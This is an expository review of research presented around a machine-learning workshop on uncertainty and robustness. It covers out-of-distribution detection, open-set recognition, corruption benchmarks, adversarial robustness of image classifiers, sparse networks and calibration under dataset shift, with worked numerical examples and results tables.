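Hein and colleagues tested whether scaling also causes overconfidence when pixel values are within the permitted range. They multiplied random noise images by the smallest α that produced 99.9% confidence. For the digit network, the median α was only 1.5. They then brought the pixels back into the range from 0 to 1, and the network still had a confidence above 95% on 98.7% of the images. For three networks trained on colour images, the figure was at least 99.8%. Scaling thus leads to overconfidence on valid images too, though the images tested were all noise.

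Their remedy changes the training. In its simpler form, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), half of each training batch consists of noise images. Some are training images with their pixels shuffled and others are uniformly random, and the researchers blur both kinds to make them smoother. The network minimizes:

average loss on real images + λ × average log(highest class probability on noise)

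The second term is lowest when the network gives all classes the same probability. The stronger version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), searches for the change to each noise image that most raises the network's confidence, altering no pixel by more than 0.3. It then trains the network to have low confidence on the altered image.

The table gives the average confidence and the AUROC for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

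| Unfamiliar images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 80% / 0.850 | 33% / 0.978 | 26% / 0.981 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76% / 0.856 | 76% / 0.850 | 76% / 0.852 |
| Classroom photographs | 74% / 0.872 | 74% / 0.864 | 75% / 0.858 |
| Noise | 83% / 0.827 | 10% / 1.000 | 10% / 1.000 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100% / 0.035 | 99% / 0.032 | 11% / 0.999 |

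ACET did not reduce accuracy here, with a test error of 8.44% compared with 8.87% after ordinary training. It also solved the problem for noise, including noise altered to mislead the network. Results on house numbers improved a great deal as well, although the training data contained none. Neither method helped with photographs that resemble CIFAR-10 in style but show other things.

The digit network had the same difficulty with inputs similar to its training data. ACET lowered its average confidence on pictures of clothing from 65% to 24%, but on handwritten letters only from 82% to 75%. This is a serious limitation because a system in use is likely to receive inputs that resemble its training data more often than pure noise.

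Networks can also be trained on real images instead of noise. Hein and colleagues mention a concurrent method by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich, which uses existing image collections as examples of unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues preferred noise because it requires no assumption about which images the network will later receive.

The theorem also applied to networks trained with ACET, since they still had ReLU units. With enough scaling, all of them reached 99.9% confidence. The median scaling factor α rose to 3 × 10¹⁵ for digits but stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

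### Extrapolation and the shape of the training loss

David Madras's talk approached the problem through the training data rather than the network's confidence. The abstract of *Detecting Extrapolation with Influence Functions* (Madras, 2019) defines extrapolation as a conclusion that the training data leave underdetermined. It proposes testing whether adding the input to the training set would change the learned weights much. If it would, the existing data had not determined what the network should learn about such inputs.

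Retraining the network for every new input would take far too long, but an influence function estimates the change from the trained network alone:

change in weights ≈ −H⁻¹g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the new example, the direction in weight space in which that loss rises fastest. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The estimate leaves out a factor for how much the new example counts.

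Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue measures how sharply the training loss curves in that direction. A small change in the weights along a high-curvature direction makes the fit much worse, so the data determine the weights precisely in that direction. The weights can move along directions of near-zero curvature with almost no effect on the training loss.

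Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of H divides its component in each direction by that direction's eigenvalue. Suppose a network has two directions, with eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01, and the new example's gradient has a component of 1 in each. The estimated changes are 0.01 and 100, so the result depends almost entirely on the flat direction. Large networks have many eigenvalues close to zero, and small errors in measuring them make the estimate unreliable.

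In a later paper, Madras, Atwood and D'Amour (2019), in *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles*, removed the division. Their score is the length of the part of the gradient that lies in the flat directions:

score = ‖(I − UUᵀ)g‖

The columns of U are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so the formula subtracts the directions that the data determine. In the example above, the score is 1 no matter how small the second eigenvalue is. The gradient can be taken of the prediction, which needs no label. Madras and colleagues proved that, for small changes, this version of the score is proportional to the spread of predictions across a "local ensemble", a set of networks made by moving the weights randomly in the flat directions. It therefore approximates the disagreement among several networks but requires training only one.

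On four small datasets, the score's correlation with the actual disagreement among 20 separately trained networks ranged from 0.50 for diabetes data to 0.87 for wine quality.

A harder test used photographs of celebrities. In one version, every man in the training set wore glasses and no woman did. The network could therefore fit the training data by recognising either men or glasses. It misclassified 98% of new faces that broke this pattern. The table shows the AUROC for detecting such faces in four versions of the test, each pairing a label with a misleading accessory.

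| Method | Male, glasses | Male, hat | Attractive, glasses | Attractive, hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.738 | 0.677 | 0.461 | 0.433 |
| Distance to nearest familiar image | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.521 | 0.547 |
| Local ensembles, loss gradient | 0.770 | 0.684 | 0.454 | 0.456 |
| Local ensembles, prediction gradient | 0.364 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.582 |

One of the two versions of local ensembles scored best in three of the four columns, but it was not always the same version. The loss version, which tries every possible label and takes the lowest score, only narrowly beat low confidence on the male label and was worse than chance on the other label. The prediction version was worse than chance in the first column. An engineer who did not know how the new data would differ could not have known which version to use.

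### Boult's keynote: from OpenMax to Objectosphere

Boult's keynote, "The Deep Unknown", began with open-set recognition and OpenMax, the method from *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015). Softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, while OpenMax adds an "unknown" class without retraining the network.

For each known class, OpenMax averages the logits of the training images that the network classified correctly. It then measures how far each image's logits are from this average and fits a distribution to the largest distances. For a new image, OpenMax takes the top-ranked classes and uses each class's distribution to estimate how likely the image is to be an outlier for that class. It moves more of the class's logit to the unknown class when the image is more likely to be an outlier.

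Suppose an image has a logit of 8 for "shark" and 4 for "whale", but lies far from the average shark. If OpenMax moves three quarters of the shark logit to an "unknown" class, the logits become 2 for shark, 4 for whale and 6 for unknown. The softmax then gives "unknown" a probability of 87%. OpenMax rejects an image if "unknown" is the most probable class or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

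Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network that classifies images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their 80,000 test images included 15,000 from classes the network had never seen and 15,000 "fooling" images, which look meaningless to people but which the network classifies with high confidence. OpenMax handled 9,847 more images correctly than the unmodified network, and 3,450 more than the same network when it rejected low softmax probabilities at the best threshold.

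OpenMax can in principle detect the inputs in the ReLU theorem, because it measures distances between logits, and far along a ray the logits are much larger than for any training image. Hein and colleagues' claim that techniques operating on a classifier's output cannot identify such inputs is true only of techniques that use the probabilities alone.

OpenMax is weaker on unknown classes that resemble known ones. Bendale and Boult acknowledged that a new species of shark may produce nearly the same logits as a familiar species. They also expected that it would be hard to build a deceptive image that OpenMax would accept, because the image's logits for all the other classes would have to look normal too, but the attack Boult described in the keynote abstract succeeded.

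According to its abstract in the ICML workshop book, the keynote would explain why classic open-set approaches "don't really solve the problem of deep unknowns", but the abstract does not give the reasons. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) give them in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*. OpenMax works with the features that a network has already learned, so if an unknown input has the same features as a known one, no later calculation on those features can separate them.

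They illustrated this with a digit network that reduced each image to two numbers, so that they could plot its features. When they gave it Devanagari characters, many landed among the digits, and the network assigned most of them a high probability of being some digit. Adding a background class and training it on Latin letters helped, but many Devanagari characters still overlapped with the digits. A background class also forces all unknown inputs into one region of the feature space, however different they are from one another.

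Dhamija and colleagues therefore changed what the network learns. They kept the background examples but gave them no class of their own. Their Entropic Open-Set loss treats the two kinds of example differently:

known example of class c: −log(probability of c)

background example: −(1/C) Σ log(probability of each class)

With C known classes, the second line is lowest when each class has a probability of 1/C. That line is close to the noise term in CEDA, except that its examples are real images.

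The Objectosphere loss adds a condition on the length of the feature vector F(x), the set of numbers from which the network computes its logits. Dhamija and colleagues had noticed that unknown inputs often produced shorter vectors than known ones, and they wanted to widen the difference. In their conference slides, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) give the added penalty, which they multiply by a chosen weight:

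known example: max(ξ − ‖F(x)‖, 0)²

background example: ‖F(x)‖²

If the minimum length ξ is 10, a known example with a length of 6 adds 16 to the loss, and one with a length above 10 adds nothing. A background example with a length of 3 adds 9. If the final layer has no constant terms, a vector of length zero makes all the logits zero and all the classes equally probable. With this loss, the Devanagari characters lay much further from the digits in the plots, although the only background examples in training were Latin letters.

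Dhamija and colleagues reported that the method made networks trained on digits and on CIFAR-10 significantly better at handling unknown inputs. The keynote abstract also mentions unpublished work on face recognition. But the method still depends on background examples, and nobody can collect examples of every unknown class.

They also proposed scoring such systems with an Open-Set Classification Rate curve, which plots the share of known inputs that the system both accepts and classifies correctly against the share of unknown inputs that it accepts. Unlike this curve, AUROC does not measure whether a classifier labels the known classes correctly, so a digit reader that labels every 7 as a 1 can still have a perfect AUROC.

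### What the scores measure

Many OOD tests label an image only by the dataset it came from. Hein and colleagues pointed out that a handwritten "o" or "i" may look exactly like a 0 or a 1, so even an ideal digit classifier should not be unsure about every letter. If all 26 letters are equally common and these two are impossible to tell from digits, a detector that uses only shape can reach an AUROC of at most 24/26 + ½ × 2/26, or about 0.96. A higher value would mean that it was using some other difference between the datasets, such as how the pages were scanned.

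Disagreement among networks is also an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity. Madras and colleagues trained 20 networks on points from a sine wave with a gap in the middle. The networks disagreed strongly beyond the ends of the data but much less in the gap, though neither region contained training data. The paper's current title replaces "Extrapolation" with "Underspecification", a more exact description of what the score measures.

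*Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) addresses the narrower question of whether a detector's alarms are statistically significant. Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal examples close to a fixed centre, and flags a new input as anomalous if its distance from the centre exceeds a threshold. Some normal inputs will exceed the threshold by chance. An ordinary significance test on the flagged inputs would be misleading, because the detector has already selected them for their large distances. The paper's method corrects for this selection, but does not test whether the learned distance reflects the differences a user cares about.

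Like the ReLU theorem, the correction relies on the network being affine within each region of the input space. Along a line through that space, the squared distance from the centre is therefore quadratic within each region. Solving these quadratics gives exactly where on the line the detector would flag an input as anomalous. The calculation also works for Deep SAD, Ruff and colleagues' extension of Deep SVDD, which uses a few labelled anomalies to push such cases away from the centre.

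## Corruptions, attacks and changes in the data

A network can fail because of common corruptions or attacks. Researchers measure robustness to corruptions by average performance and robustness to attacks by worst-case performance. The workshop's keynotes included Suchi Saria's "Safety Challenges with Black-Box Predictors and Novel Learning Approaches for Failure Proofing" and Dawn Song's "Adversarial Machine Learning: Challenges, Lessons, and Future Directions".

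The usual average-case test is the Common Corruptions benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich, two of the workshop's organizers. It applies 15 corruptions, such as fog, blur and noise, to standard test images at five levels of severity. The mean corruption error (mCE) compares a model's errors with those of a baseline model:

mCE = average over corruptions of (model's error rate / baseline's error rate)

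Each error rate is an average over the five severities, and lower scores are better. Suppose the baseline misclassifies 40% of noisy images and 20% of foggy ones, while a new model misclassifies 20% and 26%. The ratios are 0.5 and 1.3, so the mCE is 0.9, and the new model scores better than the baseline even though it does worse on foggy images.

For the worst case, researchers choose a maximum size ε for the change and count an image as correct only if no change δ within that limit causes an error:

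robust accuracy = share of images for which the prediction at x + δ is right for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Nobody can try every δ, so researchers search for a harmful one. Projected gradient descent, a common search method, repeatedly changes the pixel values in the direction that most increases the network's error, then brings the result back within the limit. The search can miss a harmful change, so the measured accuracy may be too high.

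An attacker can change a linear model's output much more than random changes of the same size can. Suppose a model adds up 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, and every input can move up or down by 0.03. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about 0.03. An attacker who chooses every direction can move it by 0.3. With equal weights, the ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it is about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs.

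### Sparse representations

Subutai Ahmad's contributed talk was about the average case. The longer paper behind it, *How Can We Be So Dense?* (Ahmad and Scheinkman, 2019), proposed networks in which only a small share of the units are active at once. Ahmad and Scheinkman both worked at Numenta, a company that models its networks on the brain, where activity is sparse.

They treated recognition as matching. A unit stores a pattern of a active units out of n, and it responds to any input that shares at least θ of them. If the input is a random pattern with the same number of active units, the chance of a false match is:

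P(overlap ≥ θ) = Σ C(a, b) × C(n − a, a − b) / C(n, a), summed over b from θ to a

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The first factor counts the ways to pick the b shared units, the second counts the ways to pick the others, and the denominator counts all possible patterns. In the table, a fifth of the units are active and half of them must match.

| Units in the layer | Active units | Overlap needed | Chance of a false match |
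|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 2 | 16.2% |
| 40 | 8 | 4 | 3.7% |
| 60 | 12 | 6 | 0.9% |

When a fifth of the layer's units are active, every 20 extra units divide the chance of a false match by about four. Noise can turn off half of a stored pattern's active units without preventing a match. If half the layer's units are active instead, two random patterns share half their active units on average, so the chance of a false match stays above 50% however large the layer is.

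The chance falls exponentially only if the number of active units grows with the layer. If that number stays at four, the chance falls roughly with the inverse square of the layer's size, to 0.18% for 200 units. The formula also assumes that all patterns are equally likely. In a trained network, a few units may dominate, so Ahmad and Scheinkman added a "boosting" rule that favours units that have not been active recently. Their networks keep only the k most active units in each layer and set the rest to zero. In the fully connected layer, most of the weights are also fixed at zero.

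They tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by turning randomly chosen pixels almost white, at 11 levels from 0% to 50% of the image. The table gives average accuracy over all 11 levels, calculated from their counts of correct answers.

| Network | Accuracy without noise | Average over noise levels |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, one convolutional layer | 99.1% | 67.8% |
| Sparse, one convolutional layer | 98.4% | 91.2% |
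| Dense, two convolutional layers | 99.3% | 88.2% |
| Sparse, two convolutional layers | 99.1% | 94.3% |
| Sparse convolutional layers, then a layer with sparse weights but dense activity | 98.9% | 64.2% |

Ahmad and Scheinkman's sparse networks lost a little accuracy on clean digits and gained much more on noisy ones. Of the eight networks they tested, the one with sparse weights but without sparse activity gave the worst result, which contradicts their claim of a clear benefit from sparsity "at any level".

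The sparse network gave 29% more correct answers than the best dense one on recordings of spoken digits mixed with white noise, and was about as accurate on clean recordings. The abstract of the workshop version, *How Can We Be So Dense?*, also reports better resistance to noise on CIFAR-10, but gives no figures. A user in a Numenta forum thread about the paper rewrote the method from scratch and found a gain of only about 2% on CIFAR-10, against both noise and attacks. This informal test covered a single network design, but it suggests that the results on digits may not carry over to photographs.

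Random white pixels are a much narrower test than an attack, because they do not depend on the network's weights. *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness*, a 2021 workshop paper by Timpl, Entezari and colleagues, compared sparse and dense networks with the same number of weights on both corrupted data and adversarial examples. The sparse networks did as well as the dense ones, and often better, until they became so sparse that their layers were poorly connected.

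*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives a reason why sparse features can also help in the worst case. Sparsity reduces the norms that limit how far an attacker can move the output. In the linear example, replacing the 100 weights of 0.1 with 25 weights of 0.2 leaves the effect of random changes at 0.03 but halves the attacker's effect from 0.3 to 0.15. This differs from the mechanism in Ahmad's talk, which concerned accidental matches.

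### Training on altered images

A more common way to make a network robust is to alter its training images. The list of spotlight presenters in ICML's workshop book includes the surnames Yin, Gontijo Lopes, Sun, Kang and Ovadia. Researchers with those names released four closely related papers in May and June 2019, each co-written with a workshop organizer. These papers were probably the spotlights, but the list gives no titles to confirm it.

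Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, asked why training that helps a model handle some corruptions makes it worse at handling others. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry gradual changes across the image, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high frequencies carry differences between neighbouring pixels. Fog and reduced contrast mostly alter the low frequencies, while noise and many kinds of blur affect the high ones more.

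The researchers compared ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with training on images with added random noise and with adversarial training, in which the network learns from images that an attack has altered. Both alternatives made networks much less sensitive to high-frequency changes but more sensitive to the lowest frequencies. When the noise in the test images contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two. On images with the most severe loss of contrast, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 86% to 55%.

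Frequency does not fully explain robustness. Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average frequency content as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Fog is not random, so a network that learns to ignore random noise may still fail on it. They had more success with AutoAugment, an existing set of varied image changes chosen to improve accuracy on clean images. It helped with nearly all the corruptions, which suggests that variety in training matters more than resemblance to one corruption.

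*Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) examines the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on clean images. Its method, Patch Gaussian, combines two existing ones: Cutout, which replaces a random square of each training image with a uniform colour, and Gaussian augmentation, which adds noise to the whole image. Patch Gaussian adds noise only within a random square. The table gives the paper's results for one network design on CIFAR-10.

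| Training | Accuracy on clean images | mCE | mCE without the noise corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 96.2% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian | 94.1% | 0.887 | 0.995 |
| Cutout, 16-pixel square | 97.0% | 1.002 | 0.953 |
| Patch Gaussian | 96.6% | 0.797 | 0.858 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 1.049 | 1.157 |

Gaussian augmentation helped almost entirely with noise, the corruption used in training. Patch Gaussian also helped with other corruptions and slightly raised clean accuracy. Adversarial training did worse than the baseline in all three columns, so training against small worst-case changes did not protect the network against ordinary ones.

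The title's claim of robustness "without sacrificing accuracy" did not hold for every network. On ImageNet, Patch Gaussian reduced a 50-layer network's mean corruption error (mCE) from 1.00 to 0.872, but it also reduced clean accuracy from 76.4% to 76.0%. The clean accuracy of a 200-layer network did not fall.

Label smoothing makes a network less confident by training it to give the right class a probability somewhat below 100%. On ImageNet, it raised clean accuracy from 76.4% to 76.7% but also raised the mCE from 1.00 to 1.01. The increase in mCE is tiny, but it gives no sign that lower confidence makes a network more robust.

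### Robustness to more than one attack

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, examined whether training against one attack protects a network from others. They used five types of attack on a 100-class subset of ImageNet:

- L∞ attacks, which limit the change to each pixel value;
- L2 attacks, which limit the square root of the sum of squared changes;
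- L1 attacks, which limit the sum of the absolute changes;
- JPEG attacks, which limit the change to the numbers that JPEG compression uses to encode an image;
- elastic attacks, which shift pixels as though someone had stretched the picture.

Kang and colleagues used 32 attacks, with six or seven sizes of each type. They trained networks against each type at a range of sizes, then tested every network against every attack.

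Training against large elastic attacks raised accuracy against large elastic attacks and lowered it against all the others. Training against L2 attacks worked better overall than training against the more widely used L∞ attacks. It gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks but higher accuracy against the other four types. The search for elastic distortions was the hardest to carry out, and Kang and colleagues were not confident that it found the most harmful ones, so accuracy against a perfect elastic attack could be lower than they measured.

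They also showed that the choice of attack sizes can easily mislead. If the size ranges are small for some attacks and large for others, L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than they are. Testing at a single size would also have missed the harm that elastic training does to other kinds of robustness.

Tramèr and Boneh's *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* proves that, in a simple statistical model, a trade-off between robustness to different types of perturbation is unavoidable. It also reports experiments in which networks were trained against several attacks at once. On MNIST, a network trained against L∞, L1 and L2 attacks reached only 50% robust accuracy, partly because of gradient masking, in which training makes a network's gradients useless to an attacker without removing its weaknesses. The proof covers one artificial setting, so it does not show how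 large the trade-off must be for photographs.

In these years, Song co-wrote two papers related to the attacks that Kang and colleagues used. One, with Richard Shin, was about adversarial images that survive JPEG compression, which some researchers had proposed as a defence. The other, with Chaowei Xiao and others, introduced attacks that move pixels instead of changing their colours.

The two measures make corruptions and attacks seem more distinct than they are. Yin and colleagues found fixed wave patterns that raised error rates above 90% when added to ImageNet images, though people could still recognise the contents. An attacker can reuse one such pattern across images instead of searching for a separate change to each.

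### Accuracy and calibration under growing shift

Most of these experiments measured only accuracy. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured both accuracy and calibration on test data that differed increasingly from the training data. This makes their paper the most direct test of the workshop's two subjects, uncertainty and robustness, together.

The researchers compared seven methods. Three were an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling tuned on data without shift, and an ensemble that averaged the predictions of ten networks trained separately from different random starting weights. The other four were Monte Carlo dropout and mean-field variational inference, each applied either to the full network or, to reduce computation, only to the last layer.

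They measured calibration with ECE and also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, coded as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also penalizes a classifier that is well calibrated only because it gives every input the same uninformative probabilities.

| Data | Shift | Best under strong shift |
|---|---|---|
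| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Rotation or sideways movement | Variational inference |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16 corruptions at five intensities | Ensemble |
| ImageNet photographs | The same 16 corruptions | Ensemble |
| Messages from newsgroups | Messages on ten topics not used in training | Ensemble |
| Clicks on advertisements | Random replacement of categories such as product codes | Ensemble, then dropout at the most extreme shift |

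Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift grew, whatever the method. This matters to the argument for a joint field because errors become more common just as confidence becomes a poorer guide to them. Good calibration on ordinary test data did not usually carry over to shifted data.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, temperature scaling gave a low expected calibration error (ECE) when the shift was small, but the ECE rose considerably as the corruptions became stronger. It still did better than the uncorrected network on these datasets, but on the advertising data its Brier score was worse.

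A temperature chosen on clean images can leave a network overconfident on corrupted ones. Suppose engineers choose a temperature that gives a network 90% average confidence on clean images, where it is right 90% of the time. If heavy blur reduces its accuracy to 50% but its average confidence only to 75%, its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 25 percentage points. The engineers could not have learned from the clean data that the network needed a higher temperature for blurred images.

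An ensemble can lower its confidence on images where its networks disagree, even if nobody anticipated the corruption. If two networks each give 95% to "dog" on a clear photograph, their average is also 95%. If the photograph is blurred, one may give 95% to "dog" and the other 95% to "cat", so the average gives neither class much more than 50%. But the networks may also make the same mistake, which averaging cannot correct.

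Ovadia and colleagues checked whether ensembles did better only because they contain more weights. They doubled the number of filters in a single network, which improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or strong shift. They found that five networks gave most of the benefit, although ensembles of up to 50 still improved a little. Five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run as one. Balaji Lakshminarayanan, a workshop organizer and co-author of the paper, had proposed this kind of ensemble with two colleagues in 2017.

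Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on MNIST without shift but was clearly the best method under strong shift, and it was rarely both confident and wrong. The researchers could not get it to work well on ImageNet or the advertising data, and the ranking of methods on MNIST did not predict their ranking elsewhere. These results show the danger of relying on small experiments and are a reason for caution about the Bayesian comparisons by Yao and colleagues, whose tasks were smaller still. The last-layer versions did worse than the ordinary network on corrupted photographs and unfamiliar text.

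### AugMix and Uncertainty Baselines

Ensembles improve both accuracy and calibration by combining networks. AugMix, which the organizers Hendrycks, Gilmer and Lakshminarayanan published with three colleagues later in 2019, aims to improve both with a single network. It applies several random series of changes to each training image, blends the results with the original, and trains the network to make similar predictions for the different versions. This follows Yin and colleagues' finding that varied changes protect against more corruptions than noise alone. The tutorial page *Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*, by Lakshminarayanan, Tran and Snoek, lists AugMix and deep ensembles as leading methods for calibration under dataset shift.

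By 2021, there were so many methods that comparing them fairly had become a problem. A new method can look better than an old one only because its inventors spent more time tuning it. Nado, Band and colleagues (2021) responded with *Uncertainty Baselines*, a public library of carefully tuned implementations. It contained 83 baselines covering 19 methods and nine tasks, including detecting diabetic eye disease and abusive comments. Lakshminarayanan and Jasper Snoek, both organizers of the 2020 workshop, were co-authors.

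The library made joint measurement routine. For ImageNet, Nado and colleagues reported both accuracy and calibration error on the standard test images, on corrupted images, on a newly collected test set and on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that networks tend to misclassify. They also tested deferral, in which the model passes its least confident predictions to someone else and is scored for accuracy on the rest.
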